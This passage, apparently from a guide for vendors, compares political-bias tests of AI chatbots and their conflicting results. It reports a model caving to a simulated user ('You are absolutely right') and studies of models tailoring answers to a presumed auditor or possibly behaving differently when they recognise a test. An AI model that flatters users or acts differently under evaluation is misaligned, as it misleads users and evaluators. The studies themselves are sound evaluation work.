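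The vendor should repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt or the document sources change, and at least once a year under Energy's clause. Reusing the private prompts makes results comparable over time. If the vendor uses prompts that the model failed to fix the model, it should replace them in the next test, because the model may have learned the answers to those prompts without becoming more even-handed on others.

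## Why tests of the same models disagree

A vendor can test its product carefully and still fail a test that someone else designs. In June 2026, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers to political questions. A critic repeated the test, then removed the Post's instructions and some of its questions, and got 15.8 percent. Both figures seem to be accurate counts, but they measure answers to different sets of instructions and questions.

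### The Washington Post's test

The Post asked six models political questions written by researchers, with personalization turned off and answers limited to 30 words. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, a reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The published percentages are consistent with 30 questions per model, since the one answer in which GPT-5.5 gave only a right-leaning position counted as 3 percent.

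Thirty questions give a wide margin of error. For GPT-5.5's 80 percent, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 30), or about 14 points, and for Claude Opus 4.8's 43 percent it is about 18. The gap between them is 37 points, with a margin of about 23, so GPT-5.5 probably is more one-sided than Claude on questions like these. Claude and Grok 4.3 were one answer apart, a difference well within the margin of error.

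The table shows the results for four of the models, from the breakdown in Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The last column is the left-only share minus the right-only share.

| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Net lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 7 points |
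| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% | 7 points |

Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", which is right if balance means that one-sided answers cancel out over the whole test, since the two models tie in the last column. But Grok gave a one-sided answer 73 percent of the time, and a person who asks it a single question doesn't see the answers that lean the other way. Claude does much better than Grok if balance means presenting both sides in each answer.

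### The replication

The critic posted the replication, with its code and data, on an online forum. The replication covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removed features of the Post's test one after another.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Repeat with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
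| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions that failed a poll threshold | 15.8% | 0% |

The poll threshold required at least 30 percent support for each side's answer within its own party.

The reporter's scoring does not explain the difference. The critic used GPT-5.6 Sol as a grader, and its labels matched 178 of the Post's original 180. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 graded the new answers. They differed mostly on long answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, which Fable 5 more often counted as covering both sides. The critic had Gemini 3.1 Pro review those disagreements, and its verdict matched GPT-5.6 Sol's in about 90 percent of them. The critic also scored 30 answers by hand without seeing the grader's labels, and all 30 scores matched. These checks are fairly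 thorough, although OpenAI and Anthropic made both the models under test and the two main graders.

### Which changes corrected an error

Removing the word limit changes what the test measures. The Post tested what a model includes when it has room for two or three sentences, which is useful to know about a voice assistant or a summary at the top of a search page. A model can still present both sides within the limit, as Gemini did in 93 percent of its answers. The Post's result is misleading only if readers take it to describe the longer answers people usually get.

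The other instructions included "Do not give the essay a title", along with requirements to write at a ninth-grade level and avoid the first person. The critic expected the reading level to matter most, but the line about the title seemed to have a larger effect, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side. If so, the Post gave the models an unintended hint, and removing the line corrects a flaw in its test. The evidence is weak because the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

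The poll threshold corrects some scoring mistakes, but it also removed a large part of the test. Few Republicans would say yes to the Post's question about conquering territory for resources, so it is a mistake to count a model's answer as left-leaning because it argues only against conquest. The replication's figures are consistent with 30 questions asked five times each, 19 of which were kept. If so, 51 of GPT-5.5's 150 answers were left-only before the cut and 15 of 95 were afterwards, so 36 of the 55 deleted answers, about 65 percent, were left-only. All 14 of Claude's remaining left-only answers were also deleted.

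Claude's score of zero therefore depends on the threshold, and it is less certain than it looks. If a model answers a question much the same way each time, the test has only 19 independent observations, so a model with a true rate of 15 percent could score zero about one time in 20.

The critic then had the graders score the same 95 answers per model more strictly. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6 percent of its answers, including many that mentioned both sides, and Claude did so in 29.5 percent. Some of the questions were loaded, which weakens this measure. One asked whether government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail", so a model that defends academic freedom will look left-leaning. When the graders judged where each answer stood overall, they put 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, most of them only moderately,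 and 15.8 percent of Claude's. The critic concluded that the slant was real but that the Post had greatly exaggerated it.

Two readers who replied wanted a different test, though neither disputed the replication's figures. One pointed out that a model could always mention both sides and still choose the left-wing policy whenever it had to choose. The other thought bias shows up less in answers to political questions than in a model failing to follow evidence toward conclusions it tends to avoid, and suggested testing whether it reasons equally well from both sides' evidence.

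### A test in which Gemini came last

Vetto, a company that offers custom evaluations, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and two Claude models in long arguments. A Qwen model played 54 users with firm political opinions, spread evenly over left, centre and right on economic and social questions, and kept up the pressure for 26 to 30 messages in each conversation. Each tested model faced every user three times. Four grader models then checked each conversation against a list of requirements, one at a time, and a partial success counted as a failure.

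| Share of checks passed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares options in equal depth | 85% | 87% | 96% | 90% |
| Keeps its position under pressure | 4% | 6% | 32% | 61% |
| Declines to endorse a side | 3% | 4% | 19% | 59% |
| All checks combined | 30% | 34% | 57% | 72% |

Gemini does well on the first row, which is the closest to what the Post measured. It came last overall because it gave in to pressure. One character, a nurse in New York, wanted Gemini to confirm that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first said there was no universally accepted answer. Ten turns later, after emotional appeals but no new evidence, it told her "You are absolutely right". The Post's test stopped after one answer, so it would have recorded only the balanced opening.

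The two results are therefore compatible. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer isolated questions might reasonably prefer Gemini, while one that expects long conversations with angry members of the public has reason to worry about it. Gemini's last place in Vetto is uncertain, though, because four points is a small gap on 54 scenarios. The simulated user was also more persistent than most people. And a model fails Vetto if it endorses a view that the user repeatedly demanded, although the executive order exempts judgments that the user prompts.

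Changing the grader changed Vetto's scores considerably, but all four graders ranked the five models in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most lenient grader, passed Grok on 80 percent of its checks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, passed it on 62 percent. The choice of grader might not matter to a vendor being compared with its competitors, but it would matter a lot to one that had to reach 70 percent.

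### Forcing an answer

Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, restricted answers more than a word limit does. It asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging or listing both sides. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

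OpenAI objected that the test used its API and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection is fair for someone who wants to know about ChatGPT, but it does not help an integrator, whose product reaches the model through the API. Convovo's instruction is a better reason for caution, because it ruled out the reply that most developers want their models to give.

The same two families of models look very different when they write open-ended texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. The models were given 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to social media posts, and researchers classified each text as neutral, for or against. GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts, and only Grok stood out, particularly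 on migration, crime and gender. The models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. An American tester might place some of these texts on the left, because the Swedish middle accepts a larger welfare state.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, asked chatbots to name in one word the party more responsible for that year's government shutdown, and then to explain the choice. It described its prompts as "entirely neutral". The wording is neutral, but someone who thinks both parties share the blame has no way to answer. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias, but it counted answers on every subject, including nonpolitical ones. A tester can get a high or a low figure by choosing which prompts to count.

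### Who seems to be asking

The same questions get different answers from a model depending on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose less, to between 85 and 93 percent.

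A separate test suggests why the shifts were so unequal. When the models were asked who was probably questioning them, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75 percent of the time they said this person wanted the Democratic answer. An ordinary bias test may therefore partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to a presumed researcher. But a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. The models could also have interpreted the Republican's request, which began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as a request for a conservative view.

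Results also depend on how testers write their prompts. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared prompts made by inserting topics into fixed sentences with prompts that an LLM wrote in the style of real users. The same model showed different leanings on the same topic depending on the type of prompt, and the fixed sentences exaggerated its leaning most when the prompt was meant to be neutral. LLMs also identified the fixed-sentence prompts as artificial much more readily than people did. A model that recognizes a test might answer it differently from a real request, although Chalkidis did not establish this.

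Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, reports on a test that gave 16 leading models the same political questionnaire dozens of times. Reordering and rewording the questions hardly affected the results, and 15 of the models stayed on the left. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found instead that instructions, language and answer format all changed the scores, but it used smaller open-weight models, whose answers may be less consistent. Rewording an agree-or-disagree statement is also a much smaller change than replacing it with a long conversation.

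### Reports from think tanks

Some reports that seem to add evidence repeat the results of earlier tests. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, says that AI models consistently lean left. The institute ran no test of its own for the brief. The brief's main evidence is an earlier study in which 23 of 24 models leaned left on 11 political questionnaires. The exception was a model trained to lean right.

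Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* then presented the conclusion as the institute's finding and quoted Burtell as saying, "What we found was a general ideological bias". An official who read the original study, the brief and the news story could easily count one set of questionnaires as three pieces of evidence. The brief's recommendation is more careful than the news coverage of it. Burtell and Mahmood want developers to publish their specifications and test results, and oppose letting the government decide what values a model should have.

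Rankings from tests that did collect new data also conflict. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published research by David Rozado that placed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro among the most biased models and xAI's Grok Beta among the least. In the 2025 survey that Harrison describes, Americans saw the least slant in Google's models and the second most in xAI's. The studies covered different versions of the models, so both rankings may have been right when they appeared, and a company's reputation for balance is poor evidence about its next model.

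### Facing a benchmark the vendor has not seen

GSA's clause lets the government run its own tests, and a vendor may know little about them beforehand. An agency might require that no more than 20 percent of a chatbot's answers be left-only or right-only. In the replication, Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded 20 percent under the Post's instructions but met the requirement without the word limit. GPT-5.5 met it only when the poll threshold removed about a third of the questions. Neither developer could have predicted from the pass mark alone whether its model would pass.

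The vendor can prepare by asking its own test questions under several conditions, changing one at a time. It could set a short word limit, require a one-word verdict, have the user state a party affiliation, or continue the argument for a dozen turns. *Whose Side Are You On?* similarly tests a model's stance on each politician's post with five direct questions and two open-ended tasks. A product that stays even-handed under most of these conditions is safer to offer than one that scores very well under only one. The results also show the vendor which kind of hidden test its product is likely to fail.

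No product can satisfy every possible test. A chatbot that refuses to name a candidate does well by Vetto's standard, but a benchmark that requires a choice may count the refusal as a failure. A vendor that trains its model to always present two sides may improve its result on a test like the Post's but fail a test of accuracy. It is better to design for the work the agency's staff will do and to record the reasons for the design.

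The agency's own test can also mislead it. Törnberg and Schimmel found weaker versions of the same shifts when the asker claimed to work for the conservative Heritage Foundation or the liberal Center for American Progress. If a benchmark's prompts mention an office of a Republican administration, the model might give more conservative answers than it would give the agency's staff. *Navigating the digital spectrum* shows that a model that picks answers at random on the Political Compass scores in the centre on average. A questionnaire that rewards central scores could therefore pass a very weak model as a moderate one.

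Before signing, the vendor should ask the agency for the test's instructions and length limits, the number of turns, who or what grades the answers, and what counts as balanced. The agency can share these details without revealing the questions, which a developer could otherwise train its model on. If the product fails, the vendor can ask for the failed answers and repeat those questions with the product's normal instructions. The vendor needs to fix any slant that persists, but if the slant disappears, it has grounds to argue that the test did not reflect how the agency uses the product.

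The vendor should also ask how many questions the test has. A chatbot that gives one-sided answers 15 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of exceeding a 20 percent limit on a 30-question test. With 200 questions, that chance falls to about 2 percent.
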